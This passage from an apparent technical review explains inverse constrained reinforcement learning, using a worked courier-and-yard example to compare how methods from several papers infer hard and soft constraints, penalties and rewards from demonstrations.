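One remedy is to give the learner a library of plausible constraints, such as the 28 road regions in Stocking and colleagues' car experiment. This rules out absurd explanations, but imposing every constraint that no demonstration violates would still give the highest likelihood, so the learner also needs a limit on how many it may pick. Stocking and colleagues reported only one constraint, and Scobee and Sastry used a stopping threshold.

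Another remedy is to penalise large constraint sets, as Anwar and colleagues do with their regulariser. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) makes small size part of the definition. Of all the constraints that would make the demonstrator's behaviour optimal, it counts only those that forbid the fewest state-action pairs. Nothing in the demonstrations supports this modelling choice, since the real constraint may well be larger, as it would be if the owner of a yard had closed the whole site.

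A learner that prefers the smallest set of constraints can miss some. In two of Yue and colleagues' four grid worlds, the similarity between the inferred and true constraints levelled off below a perfect score. The learner found the forbidden cells that blocked a more rewarding route but missed those that made no difference to the demonstrator. These omissions, like the diagonal move that Scobee and Sastry's learner missed, matter only if the start or the goal changes.

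The learner can also assume a form for the constraint, which can let it infer more from a few demonstrations. Chou and colleagues simulated a robot that slips on slopes of 0.05 or more. The learner had a map of the slope at every point and divided the range of slopes into steps of 0.005, so it had to classify only about 30 intervals rather than every point on the map. From one demonstration it recovered the limit exactly, and the limit applied even to hills the robot had never approached. But this generalization depends on the assumption that slope is what matters. If the robot had been avoiding mud that happened to lie on the steep ground, the learner could have inferred an equally precise but incorrect slope limit.

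### What an unused better route proves

The 2018 method of Chou and colleagues can separate conclusions that follow from the demonstrations from those that reflect only the learner's built-in preferences. It divides the space into cells and gives each one an unknown value, 1 for forbidden or 0 for allowed. Every cell that a demonstration crosses must be 0. Any trajectory that would have been better than the demonstration must contain at least one forbidden cell, because an optimal demonstrator would otherwise have taken it, so the values of its cells must add up to at least 1.

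An integer program (an optimisation over whole-number values) searches for an assignment that meets all these conditions, and usually there are many. A cell that no demonstration crossed must be forbidden if setting it to 0 leaves no solution. The 2020 method uses the same test. Each cell is either shown safe by a demonstration, implied to be forbidden, or undetermined.

Suppose route A crosses three cells of the yard: the gate (1), the loading bay (2) and the back lane (3). The courier hasn't visited any of them, so there are eight possible sets of forbidden cells, including the empty set. Three trips then rule out some of these sets.

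| Trip | What it proves | Possible sets left |
|---|---|---|
| The courier passes up a better route through 1, 2 and 3 | At least one of the three is forbidden | 7 (all but the empty set) |
| On another job, the courier passes up a better route through 2 and 3 | At least one of 2 and 3 is forbidden | 6 ({1} drops out) |
| On a third job, the courier drives through 3 | 3 is allowed | 2 ({2} and {1, 2}) |

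The loading bay must be forbidden, because it is the only remaining explanation for the second trip. The three trips don't show whether the gate is forbidden too. The only better route through the gate also crosses the loading bay, so the ban on the loading bay already explains why the courier didn't take that route. A learner that chooses the smallest set of constraints that explains the trips would infer that the gate is open, and one that forbids everything unvisited would infer that it is closed.

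We also can't tell from the demonstrations whether the ring road is forbidden, since it isn't part of any route better than the one the courier took. The maximum-entropy model gave weak evidence that it is, but only by assuming that the courier sometimes takes a worse route.

Chou and colleagues (2020) explain how a planner can use this classification. The planner first searches for a path that stays within the states guaranteed to be safe. If it finds none, it can use a path that avoids the states guaranteed to be forbidden, but that path may be unsafe.

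Chou and colleagues counted the possible sets of forbidden cells in a 5-by-5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden region. There were 2²⁵ sets at first, or about 34 million. Excluding sets that contained a cell crossed by any of four demonstrations left 256, and excluding those that allowed a better route than the one demonstrated left 3. These three sets differ only in two cells. No additional task could separate them, because no task in that grid has a better route that crosses just one of the two.

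### How far the proof reaches

The learner also cannot prove that a state is forbidden if it lies too deep inside a forbidden region. If a van moves at most five metres per time step, the learner can prove a state forbidden only if it lies within five metres of the region's edge. Chou and colleagues derive this limit by noting that every other state on the better trajectory must be known to be safe, so the forbidden state must be one step away from a safe one. If the van's motion is continuous, the learner can prove only that the edge itself is forbidden.

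A complete five-metre strip would keep the van out, since the van can't jump over it, but in practice the strip has gaps. If the demonstrator is minimizing path length, driving in a straight line proves nothing, because no path is shorter. The learner also can't prove much along the straight side of an obstacle, where every shorter path has more than one state inside the obstacle. A van that turns slowly gives the learner fewer alternative trajectories to compare. A fast van also has to avoid places from which it couldn't stop in time, so the area it avoids can be larger than the area where harm occurs.

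The learner can infer more from a better trajectory when fewer of its states could be forbidden. Suppose the trajectory has ten states, each in its own cell, and only the first and last are known to be safe. Learning that at least one of the other eight is forbidden rules out only one of the 256 ways to label those cells safe or forbidden. If the learner instead finds a better trajectory by moving a single state of the demonstration, the new state must be forbidden, which rules out half of the possible labelings. Chou and colleagues therefore generate alternatives to short stretches of a demonstration.

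Their proof that the implied-forbidden cells are forbidden assumes that each cell is entirely safe or entirely forbidden, and that the sampled states of a trajectory include every cell it crosses. If the sampling skips the cell where the violation happened, the program may mark an allowed cell as forbidden instead. The experiments didn't enforce the second assumption, and in one with a simulated car, the learner marked some allowed cells as forbidden.

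When the researchers wanted a single answer, they chose the assignment in which neighbouring cells agreed most. This reproduced a U-shaped obstacle without error in one test, but it is not guaranteed to be correct.

### Several tasks under one constraint

A different task can make a different route attractive. For example, a delivery at the edge of town might make the ring road the fastest route. The learner then has to drop its ban on the ring road if the courier takes it, but has real evidence for the ban if the courier avoids it.

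*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* builds on this idea. It assumes that each task's reward is known and that all tasks share one constraint. The method runs a loop like ICRL's, but with a separate policy for each task. At each update, it searches for the constraint that penalises these policies most relative to the demonstrators, summed over all tasks. Only constraints that every demonstrator satisfies are candidates.

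The paper gives a condition under which the tasks completely determine the constraint. It describes each policy by its *occupancy measure*, which is how often the policy uses each state-action pair. The policy's expected cost is the sum of these frequencies, each weighted by the unknown cost of its state-action pair. To determine the costs, the learner needs as many different demonstrator policies as there are state-action pairs. Each policy must be able to earn more without the constraint, and none may be a mixture of the others. A 9-by-9 grid with eight moves per cell would need 648 policies.

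The condition also requires each policy to sometimes use every state-action pair it could reach. A courier who never enters the yard doesn't meet that requirement, so the result doesn't cover hard constraints. The researchers call their assumptions quite strong and argue that identifying the constraint everywhere is too ambitious, because a new agent will have reason to visit only some states.

A second result assumes only that tasks come at random from a fixed distribution. The number of tasks needed is then on the order of

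K = log(|F| / δ) · (2T / ε)²

where |F| is the number of candidate constraints, δ is the acceptable chance of failure, T is the number of steps in a run and ε is the acceptable error in the estimated excess cost. With 1,000 candidates, a 5 per cent chance of failure and an error of a tenth of the run length, K is about 4,000, up to a constant factor. The guarantee is that new policies will be nearly as safe and as successful as the demonstrators on average. It allows a bad result on any particular task.

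The main experiment had only ten tasks. In each, a simulated four-legged robot crossed a maze to one of several goals. It could pass through the walls, with a penalty of 1 for each step through them. A constraint learned from a single task contained false walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning ten constraints separately also failed, whether the researchers averaged them or forbade everything that any of them forbade. A single constraint trained on all ten tasks came close to the true maze. The researchers didn't hold back any tasks, so this is good evidence that covering more tasks helps, but it doesn't show how well the constraint would work on a new one.

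### Putting probabilities on what remains

When several constraint sets fit, a Bayesian learner can give each one a probability. In the yard example, suppose each cell has an independent prior probability of 10 per cent of being forbidden. After the first trip, the probability is 37 per cent for each of the three cells. After the second, it is 53 per cent for the loading bay and the back lane, and back to 10 per cent for the gate. The third trip settles the other two cells and leaves the gate at 10 per cent, which is the prior and reflects nothing learned from the demonstrations.

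Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe several methods that estimate a distribution over constraints. One, by Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022), infers hard constraints in discrete environments without needing the transition probabilities. Subramanian and colleagues object that these methods then use the average constraint, which doesn't reflect how uncertain the learner is.

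In the yard, each cell is more likely to be open than forbidden after the first trip. A learner that judged each cell by its average would therefore treat all three as open, which is the one combination the trip ruled out.

Subramanian and colleagues let the user choose a confidence level and aim for a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability. A network compares a new trajectory with each demonstration and produces fractional counts of evidence for and against the trajectory being allowed. These counts define a beta distribution over the trajectory's score. The learner uses a low quantile of this distribution instead of the mean. At 90 per cent confidence, the score has a 90 per cent probability of exceeding this value.

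For example, with one count in favour and none against, the mean score is 0.67, but the learner uses 0.32. With twenty in favour, the mean is 0.95 and the learner uses 0.90. The constraint therefore starts out strict and loosens as demonstrations accumulate. If a policy trained under it earns too little reward, the user knows to collect more demonstrations or accept less confidence.

On noisy versions of the benchmark's five robot tasks, the method at 70 per cent confidence reduced the share of runs with a violation to below 30 per cent on every task except the pendulum. On Walker, at 80 per cent confidence, the share fell below 20 per cent with 100, 200 or 300 demonstrations, and the reward rose with the number of demonstrations. Higher confidence led to fewer violations and less reward.

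These tests don't quite check the claim. The confidence level is supposed to be the probability that the inferred constraint is strict enough, but the researchers measured how often a trained policy broke the true constraint. A policy can behave well under an inferred constraint that is too loose if it has no reason to do the forbidden things that constraint allows, and it can break an inferred constraint that is strict enough. A direct test would repeat the whole inference many times and count how often the inferred constraint covered everything that was actually forbidden.

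In a test on 500 trajectories per task, half of them allowed, the network's scores were better calibrated than those of the earlier variational method on four tasks and about equally calibrated on the pendulum. The newer method is slow because it compares every new trajectory with every demonstration. The robot experiments took 80 hours on average.

### Describing every constraint that fits

Yue and colleagues try to recover the whole set of cost functions that explain the demonstrator, which they call the *feasible cost set*. They sort state-action pairs by *advantage*, which is the extra reward from taking an action once and then following the demonstrator's policy, compared with following that policy throughout. For a hard constraint, the rules are:

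- An action that the demonstrator takes has no cost.
- An action that the demonstrator doesn't take has a positive cost if its advantage is positive.
- An action that the demonstrator doesn't take has no cost if its advantage is zero or negative.

Choosing A would give the courier an advantage of 2 points, so A must have a cost. C has an advantage of −2, so under the preference for the smallest constraint set it has no cost. For a hard constraint, that preference leaves only the size of each positive cost undetermined, and the size doesn't affect what is forbidden.

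The learner has to estimate the dynamics and the demonstrator's policy by exploring. For the simpler of two exploration strategies, Yue and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed grows no faster than

σ² · S · A / ((1 − γ)² · ε²)

apart from logarithmic factors. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, γ is the discount factor and ε is the permitted error. The factor σ is roughly proportional to 1 / ((1 − γ)² · d), where d is the smallest non-zero advantage in absolute terms. Halving d makes the bound about four times as large, so small differences in reward are expensive to detect. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes it about a million times as large.

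The other strategy explores only with policies that could still be optimal. Its bound is never worse, and it needed the fewest samples of the six strategies tested in the grid worlds.

Both results assume that the learner sees what the demonstrator would do in every state the learner visits. Recordings of ten trips don't provide that for streets the trips never reached, so the courier would have to be available to say which way to turn there.

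The guarantee is also about recovering the feasible set, which may not contain the true constraint. If the ring road really is closed, the true constraint is larger than necessary to explain the courier's trips, so the feasible set excludes it by definition. More samples would then bring the learner closer to a set in which the ring road is open.

### Asking for a more informative demonstration

If the learner can request demonstrations, it can choose tasks that would settle what is still undetermined. To learn whether the gate is forbidden, it needs a job whose best route crosses the gate and otherwise only cells known to be safe. The gate is open if the courier takes that route and forbidden if not.

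*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* does something similar for continuous motion. It represents the constraint with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions that gives an estimate and a variance at every point. The variance is small near the data and grows further away. Each round has five steps:

1. Use the KKT conditions to find where the demonstrations touch the constraint, and which way its boundary faces there.
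2. Fit the Gaussian process to these points.
3. Draw several possible constraint functions from it, and find the point on each one's boundary where the variance is largest.
4. Choose start and goal positions for which the shortest permitted path should press against that point.
5. Request the demonstrations and add them to the data.

The fourth step is hard because the shape of the boundary there is unknown. If the forbidden region bulges outwards, it helps to put the start and goal on either side of the bulge. If the boundary curves inwards, it works better to put them on a line that runs straight through it. The method requests demonstrations of both types.

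The researchers compared this with choosing starts and goals at random. The table shows the share of test points that each approach classified correctly.

| Simulated system | Chosen by the method | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, first constraint | 99.96% | 97.88% |
| Unicycle, second constraint | 100% | 99.12% |
| Unicycle, third constraint | 99.56% | 94.92% |
| Quadcopter | 99.19% | 94.23% |

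Even random choices did well by this measure, because most points are far from a boundary and easy to classify. The remaining errors were mostly near the boundaries, where a robot taking the shortest path would go. On the quadcopter, the method reduced the error rate from 5.8 to 0.8 per cent. The researchers also report better results on a robot arm with seven joints, in simulation and on hardware, but give no accuracy figures for it because a seven-dimensional space is difficult to sample.

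An optimisation program planned the demonstrations using a known cost function and the true constraint, so it is easy to request a path from almost anywhere. The learner looks for starting points close to the suspected boundary and accepts some with only a 55 per cent estimated chance of being safe, or even 30 per cent. A planning program can harmlessly reject any that are unsafe, but a real robot placed at one of these points might already be in the forbidden region.

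## Telling a constraint from a reward penalty

A courier who never drives through the yard may be obeying a rule or avoiding a fee. Suppose the yard's owner charges for each crossing, and the nominal model leaves out this charge, which is worth 5 points. Route A is then worth −9 instead of −4, so a courier who is allowed to use it will still take route B on most trips. If the learner can't assume that the reward is known, it has to infer whether the courier is forbidden to use the yard or just prefers to avoid it.

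### Several explanations for the same ten trips

The table compares a ban on A with three sizes of penalty, keeping β at 1. The last column is for a new task in which roadworks add 8 minutes to both the street and the ring road, so A scores 10 points more than B before any penalty.

| Explanation | Share of trips on A | Share on B | Log-likelihood of ten trips on B | Share on A during the roadworks |
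|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is forbidden | 0 | 0.881 | −1.27 | 0 |
| A costs 10 more | 0.0003 | 0.880 | −1.27 | 0.468 |
| A costs 5 more | 0.042 | 0.844 | −1.70 | 0.992 |
| A costs 3 more | 0.245 | 0.665 | −4.08 | 0.999 |

The ten trips are only about 1.5 times as probable under a ban as under a penalty of 5, a difference of 0.43 nats. A courier facing that penalty would use A on one trip in 24, and so has a 65 per cent chance of not using it in ten trips. Making the ban 20 times as likely as the penalty would take about 70 trips without A, or about 10,000 if the penalty were 10.

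The explanations predict very different behaviour during the roadworks. An agent with a penalty of 5 prefers A to B by e⁵, or 148 to 1, while an agent with the constraint never takes A. Even with a penalty of 10, which fits the old records almost perfectly, the agent goes through the yard on nearly half its trips.

If the real courier still took B during the roadworks, that single trip would favour the ban over a penalty of 5 by 4.9 nats, more than ten times as much as the ten ordinary trips did. This is why demonstrations from several tasks help. But a penalty of 15 would explain the new trip as well as the old ones. Avoidance can only show that the penalty is probably above some level, and making the alternative route worse raises that level.

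Making the penalty enormous would turn an ordinary dislike of the yard into a ban. A penalty larger than anything the agent could gain in the yard would keep a near-optimal agent out on every task, and an infinite penalty is a ban. Maximum likelihood favours larger penalties whether the yard is disliked or forbidden, because the likelihood of the ten trips keeps rising with the penalty. Someone who already knows that the yard is off limits can safely choose a huge penalty, but the learner is supposed to infer whether it is.

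### When a penalty can replace a constraint

For a soft constraint, there is a penalty that reproduces the constrained behaviour exactly. The reason is *Lagrangian duality*. Take a demonstrator who maximises expected reward plus an entropy bonus, while keeping the expected cost E[c] within a budget b. The limit can be moved into the objective:

maximise E[r − λ · c] + (1/β) · H(π)

Here λ is the Lagrange multiplier from ICRL's training step. For a fixed λ, this is an ordinary unconstrained problem, and at the right value, λ*, its solution is the constrained optimum.

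*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) proves this equivalence for finite sets of states and actions under two conditions. First, some policy must satisfy the limits with some margin (Slater's condition). Second, the objective must be strictly curved, as it is with an entropy bonus, so that only one policy is optimal.

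Suppose that crossing the yard costs 1 and the budget is 0.1, so the courier may use A on one trip in ten. With β at 1, λ* is 4.07. A courier with no limit but a penalty of 4.07 on A would choose each of the three routes exactly as often as the courier with the budget. The two explanations therefore have equal likelihoods however many trips the learner records, whereas the hard constraint had a small advantage of 0.43 nats over the alternative.

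The equivalence holds only at one value of λ, λ*, which depends on everything else in the problem. If the budget falls from 10 per cent of trips to 5 per cent, λ* rises from 4.07 to 4.82. During the roadworks, with the original 10 per cent budget, λ* is 12.07. An agent that kept the old penalty of 4.07 would then drive through the yard on 99.7 per cent of trips.

Both conditions matter. A hard constraint has a budget of zero, which leaves no room to spare. No finite penalty can reproduce it for a demonstrator with an entropy bonus. Without the bonus, the best policy under a penalty may not be unique. For example, an optimal courier with a budget of 0.1 takes A on exactly one trip in ten. The matching penalty of 2 makes A and B equally good, so taking A on every trip is also optimal.

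### Recovering the reward when the constraint is known

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study the reverse of the usual inference problem. Their learner knows the costs and budgets and has to find the reward. With an entropy bonus, they show that a reward r explains the demonstrator's policy π if and only if it has the form

r(s, a) = (1/β) · log π(a | s) + shaping + Σ λᵢ · cᵢ(s, a), with every λᵢ ≥ 0

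The sum includes only the *active* constraints, those whose budget the demonstrator uses up. "Shaping" means any term η(s) − γ · E[η(s′)], where η gives each state a number, γ is the discount factor and s′ is the next state. When these terms are discounted and summed over a trajectory, the amount subtracted for each next state cancels, in expectation, the amount added on reaching it. The expected total depends only on the starting state, so shaping can't change which policy is best.

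A limit on an agent's behaviour can hide how strongly it prefers an action. In one example from the research, an agent chooses between two actions with rewards of 0 and 2, and may take the second at most three quarters of the time. Without the limit it would take the second action 88 per cent of the time, so with the limit it does so exactly three quarters of the time. An observer who ignores the limit sees odds of 3 to 1 and infers that the second action is worth log 3, or 1.10, more than the first. An observer who knows about the limit can conclude only that the difference is at least 1.10, because the agent would behave the same way whether the difference was 2 or 200.

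This matters when the learner reuses the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that every inferred reward gives the right behaviour under slightly different dynamics and arbitrary budgets only if the data determine the reward up to a constant. The data never determine it that precisely if the learner places no restrictions on the reward and there is more than one state.

Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of known features can fix this. The data then determine the weighted sum if and only if no nonzero combination of the features can be written as a combination of shaping terms and constraint costs. If the dynamics and costs are known, the learner can check this condition by computing matrix ranks. The condition fails for the courier if the reward may contain a term for crossing the yard and the yard is also the suspected constraint. More trips can't help there, because the reward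 term and the constraint cost are the same quantity.

The researchers tested the theory in a 36-cell grid with two restricted areas. They gave the learner the demonstrator's exact visiting frequencies so that a shortage of data couldn't affect the result. The demonstrator's reward was zero except in two cells. The table shows how much worse the learned policy was than the best one, first under the original budgets and then with the limits removed.

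| Learner | Cells that may carry reward | Loss under the original budgets | Loss with the limits lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the constraints | The 20 on the edge | below 10⁻¹⁴ | below 10⁻¹² |
| Knows the constraints | All 36 | below 10⁻⁹ | 0.0017 |
| Ignores the constraints | The 20 on the edge | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Ignores the constraints | All 36 | 0.010 | 0.59 |

Only the rewards confined to the edge meet the rank condition. A learner that knew the constraints and used them lost almost nothing in either case. The last row is more worrying, because a learner that folded the constraints into a flexible reward looked nearly right on the original task, but its loss was 59 times as large once the limits changed. The test removed the limits, so it measured missed opportunities rather than danger. Tightening a limit would be a more relevant test for safety, and judging by the courier's numbers,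 a fixed penalty would probably fail that test too.

Imitating the demonstrator on the original task is a much easier problem. For rewards with d features, each at most R in size, and weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1, the paper gives a sufficient number of trajectories of

N = (32R² / ε²) · log(2d / δ)

to come within ε of the demonstrator's performance with probability 1 − δ, provided that the trajectories are long enough. With 36 features, R = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, N is about 23,000. No such number exists for transfer when the rank condition fails, since the missing information isn't in the trajectories.

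### Soft constraints and the choice of scale

If the reward is known instead, the learner can solve the same formula for the constraint term. For one active soft constraint, this gives the product λ · c, up to shaping, but not λ and c separately. For example, setting c = 1 for the yard with λ = 4.07 gives the same behaviour as setting c = 10 with λ = 0.407.

The budget has the same ambiguity, because multiplying every cost and the budget by the same positive number doesn't change which policies are allowed. For example, a crossing cost of 1 with a budget of 0.1 and a crossing cost of 10 with a budget of 1 both allow crossing on one trip in ten. The ambiguity is harmless as long as the cost function and budget stay together, but the cost function can't define a soft constraint on its own.

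In *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, Gaurav and colleagues (2023) fix a cost limit in advance and learn the cost function by alternating two steps. The first finds the policy that earns the most reward while keeping the current cost within the limit. The second adjusts the cost function to raise the cost of the policies found so far as much as possible, while keeping the demonstrator's average cost within the limit.

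A second courier always chooses the best permitted plan and uses A on one trip in ten. The budget, which limits average cost per trip, is 0.1. Nothing has a cost at first, so the learner's first policy always takes A. The learner then raises the cost of A to 1 and stops there, because a higher cost would put the courier over budget. The next policy can take A on at most one trip in ten, which matches the courier. With a budget of 1, the learner would have stopped at 10 and found the same limit on A.

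A hard-constraint learner would have dropped the ban on the yard the first time this courier used the yard. A soft-constraint learner can represent a rule that allows occasional exceptions, but it treats every exception as permitted, so it can't distinguish a courier who has an allowance from one who sometimes breaks the rules.

### Is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning enough?

If a penalty can stand in for a constraint, as duality suggests, the learner could infer the penalty with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning and skip the constrained problem. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) argue in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this often works at least as well as solving the constrained problem.

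They start from a version of ICRL with three nested parts:

maximise over c, maximise over λ, minimise over π: J(π_E, r − λ · c) − J(π, r − λ · c)

Here J(π, f) is the total of f that policy π collects, and π_E is the demonstrator's policy. The learner looks for a cost that makes the demonstrator look as good as possible compared with the best alternative. Hugessen and colleagues observe that λ is redundant if the set of possible costs is a *convex cone*, which here means that multiplying any cost function in the set by a non-negative number gives another function in the set. A penalty of 5 on the yard can be written as a cost of 1 with λ at 5, or as a cost of 5 without λ. Dropping λ leaves two nested parts, as in inverse reinforcement learning.

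Classifiers with outputs between 0 and 1, like those of Anwar and colleagues, don't form a cone, so they need the multiplier. Hugessen and colleagues use a network with unbounded outputs. Their simplest version clips the outputs to between 0 and 20, which they admit violates the theorem's assumption. The improved version replaces the clipping with an output function that lets through only weak negative values, and adds a penalty on the squared cost of the demonstrator's own steps. It also estimates future reward and future cost with separate networks, and periodically resets the last layer of the cost estimator and the policy so they can adapt as the learned cost changes.

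They tested both versions on the five robot tasks in Liu and colleagues' benchmark, training for five million steps with each of five random seeds. They compared the methods' reward and violation rate using four summary statistics, including the mean and the median.

The simplest version had a significantly lower violation rate than ICRL on three of the four statistics, and its reward was generally higher, though not always significantly. The improved version earned significantly more reward on all four and had significantly fewer violations on three. Most of the improvement between the two versions came from replacing the clipping. Separate estimators and resets helped slightly when combined, but neither helped alone.

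The results for individual tasks are less clear. On three of the five, at least one of the new variants earned more reward than ICRL, with confidence intervals that didn't overlap, at a similar violation rate. On the other two, the intervals overlapped for both measures. The methods also differ in their reinforcement learning algorithm, not just in the number of nested parts. The new method trained its policies with soft actor-critic, while ICRL used PPO. ICRL did poorly when the researchers tried it with soft actor-critic, so they compared against the published PPO version. They conclude that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can compete with ICRL, but not that it is always better. That seems right, and the result is still useful because they had to tune only one setting, the learning rate of the cost network.

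Yue and colleagues (2025) compare ICRL with *inverse reward correction*, which adds an inferred term to the known reward so that the demonstrator's behaviour becomes optimal. They prove that reward correction needs fewer samples. However, the corrected reward may fail to keep an agent safe in a new environment, a problem that transferring the constraint itself largely avoids. They also derive conditions under which a transferred constraint gives nearly optimal behaviour, and report that experiments in several environments agree with the theory.

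The two sides disagree less than it seems. Hugessen and colleagues propose using the learned function as the cost in a new constrained problem, with a new multiplier, rather than carrying a fixed penalty over to the new task. During the roadworks, an agent that reuses the courier's penalty of 5 takes A on 99 per cent of trips, while one that multiplies the penalty by 2.9 takes A on only 1 per cent. Finding that multiplier means solving the constrained problem, but only once for each new task instead of inside every round of inference.

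Their experiments don't test this transfer, because each policy ran on the same task from which the learner had inferred the cost. The GAIL variant is also a form of inverse reinforcement learning, and it failed after transfer, which is a reason for caution.

Rescaling also assumes that whatever the learner penalised is a rule, and neither a theorem nor a better algorithm removes the need for that assumption. If the 5 points were a crossing charge, the courier would accept losing them to avoid the roadworks, and an agent that raised the penalty until it stopped using A would give up 5 points on every trip for no reason. If the yard is forbidden, an agent that treats the 5 points as a charge breaks the rule almost every day. For a safety constraint the second mistake is usually much worse, which is a reason to transfer the penalty as a constraint when in doubt, but not evidence that a constraint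 exists.

### When the reward leaves something out

A penalty missing from the nominal model can produce a spurious constraint, as the toll on route A did. Suppose the yard is open and free, but has a steep ramp that uses battery charge worth 5 points. A ban on the yard fits the ten trips 0.43 nats better than this true explanation, so checking the model's fit would not reveal the mistake.

The error shows when the omitted cost changes. On the way back, the ramp runs downhill and driving it uses no charge, so the courier would save two minutes by going through the yard. A learner that has mistaken the cost of the climb for a rule against driving through the yard will send its agent the long way round in both directions.

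The same thing happens with continuous motion. In the earlier example of a demonstrator moving along a line, stopping at x had a penalty of (x − 5)², and a stop at 3 implied a limit at 3. Now suppose there is no limit, but going further takes effort, which adds a penalty of w · x². The best stopping point is then 5 / (1 + w), which is 3 when w is two thirds. One recording of a stop at 3 therefore fits the limit and the effort penalty equally well. If the target moves from 5 to 10, a demonstrator with the limit still stops at 3, but one with the effort penalty stops at 6.

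A driver who takes bends slowly for the passengers' comfort can look like one obeying a low speed limit, and a learner whose reward function includes only travel time will infer the limit. A sharp cutoff in behavior that stays the same across different goals is reasonable evidence of a constraint, but if the cutoff shifts with the goal, the reward function is probably missing a term.

The natural fix is to add the missing term with an unknown weight, but this gives the learner more ways to explain a detour. As in Chou and colleagues' tests with unknown cost weights, it matters whether the uncertain terms could produce the same detour as the constraint, not how many there are.

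### Staying within what demonstrators have done

A learner can also avoid choosing between explanations. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) describes Lindner and colleagues' cautious method, which works even if the safe demonstrators have different rewards.

The method describes each demonstrator by a vector f of average features, such as the share of trips on each route. It assumes that every hidden constraint limits a weighted sum of these features, c · f ≤ b, with unknown weights and an unknown limit. If demonstrators 1 to n all satisfy the constraint, then for any non-negative weights wᵢ that add up to 1,

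c · (w₁f₁ + … + wₙfₙ) = w₁(c · f₁) + … + wₙ(c · fₙ) ≤ b

Every mixture of safe averages is therefore safe. These mixtures form the *convex hull* of the demonstrators' vectors, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. The argument works for any number of constraints, and the demonstrators don't have to be good at their tasks as long as they are safe.

Suppose one courier always takes B, another always takes C because it has fewer traffic lights, and a third takes A on one trip in ten and B on the rest. The hull allows any split between B and C, with A on up to one trip in ten. The learner doesn't need to know whether the third courier has a limited allowance or is penalized for each crossing. During the roadworks, an agent restricted to the hull will use A on exactly one trip in ten, even if the yard is open to everyone.

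The guarantee holds only if the averages are accurate and the features include whatever the rule is about. A courier allowed to use the yard on one trip in ten has about a one in four chance of using it at least twice in ten recorded trips, and the hull would then permit at least twice the true limit. If the third vector recorded only distance and time, the hull might contain a route through the yard that no courier was allowed to take.

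*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* also uses an example with two actions to prove that one penalty shared between tasks can fail to reproduce constrained behaviour. The same problem arises with the courier whose budget is 0.1. If this courier is perfectly optimal, a penalty explains the occasional use of A only if it makes A and B exactly equal, which requires a penalty of 2 on an ordinary day and 10 during the roadworks. No single penalty meets both requirements, but the constraint "at most one trip in ten" explains the behaviour on both days. A large enough shared penalty would work if the constraint were hard and there were a limit on how much an agent could gain, so the proof is mainly a problem for treating soft constraints as penalties.

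### Inferring preferences and constraints together

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* takes the more ambitious course of inferring both at once. Its learner isn't told which type of demonstrator produced each trajectory. Each round has three steps:

1. Estimate the probability that each trajectory came from each type.
2. Update the share of each type in the data and its reward weights, giving each trajectory influence in proportion to those probabilities.
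3. Add bans on unvisited states with the greedy search.

Step 2 raises each reward weight if the demonstrators encounter its feature more often than the current model predicts, and lowers it if they encounter it less often. If nobody enters the yard, step 2 keeps lowering the yard's weight as long as the model predicts some visits. Once step 3 bans the yard, the predicted visits drop to zero and the weight stops changing. The learned penalty for entering the yard therefore depends partly on how many updates the learner made before the ban.

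Competition between the penalty and the constraint can also stop the learner from adding the constraint. With no penalty on A, forbidding it gains the courier's learner 2.02 nats per trip. After step 2 has learned a penalty of 5, forbidding A gains only 0.043 nats, below a threshold of 0.05. The learner would then report a large penalty and no constraint, and its agent would drive through the yard as soon as the roadworks began.

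In the 6-by-6 grid experiment, one type of demonstrator prefers grass and the other prefers rocks. The reward features are the terrain types, including the impassable water, so the learner can model the avoidance of water as a preference, a constraint or both. It marked water as forbidden and also gave it a negative weight for each type of demonstrator. It recovered the preferences for grass and rocks with the right signs. No trajectory touches the water, so the data don't show how much a demonstrator would dislike it if it were allowed.

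The trajectories also barely distinguish two types from one. Over 50 random data sets, the average log-likelihood per trajectory was −203.70 with two types and −203.73 with one. The researchers call the improvement statistically significant, but it amounts to less than one nat over 20 trajectories. The user must also choose the number of types beforehand. If that number is too low, the learner may merge two sensible preferences into one distorted reward, which can make an ordinary preference look like a constraint.

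## When the demonstrator is suboptimal or breaks the constraint

So far the courier has known every route, mostly chosen well among them and, with few exceptions, followed the rules. Real demonstrators are less reliable. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in their benchmark paper that inference methods typically assume demonstrators maximise reward and satisfy every constraint, but that many demonstrators, including people, don't always try to do either. Even the benchmark's own computer-generated demonstrators weren't optimal. On some easier tasks, policies trained under an inferred constraint did better than an agent trained under the true constraint using the same method that had produced the demonstrations.

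The learner infers a constraint that doesn't exist when the demonstrator avoids something permitted, and can miss a real one when the demonstrator does something forbidden. Random errors by the demonstrator can cause both mistakes.

### Detours that no rule explains

Suppose the yard is open and the courier takes route B out of habit. Ten trips along B still favour a ban on A by 20.2 nats, because the likelihood counts each trip as a separate decision that adds 2.02 nats. But if the courier chose a route on the first day and never reconsidered it, the ten trips reflect one decision and provide only 2.02 nats, or odds of 7.5 to 1. A courier who picked a route at random on the first day and stuck to it would produce this record with a probability of one third, slightly higher than the 0.28 under a ban.

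A demonstrator's ignorance of an option is harder to detect. A courier who has never heard of route A chooses between B and C, just as a courier who is forbidden to use A would. Every possible record of trips is equally probable under both explanations, so no number of trips on this job can show which is correct.

A cautious courier may avoid the whole yard even when they know that only the loading bay is closed. The ten trips then support a ban on A as strongly as before, although A may run along a permitted lane. With Stocking and colleagues' model car, the learner likewise treated the driver's safety margin as part of the obstacle.

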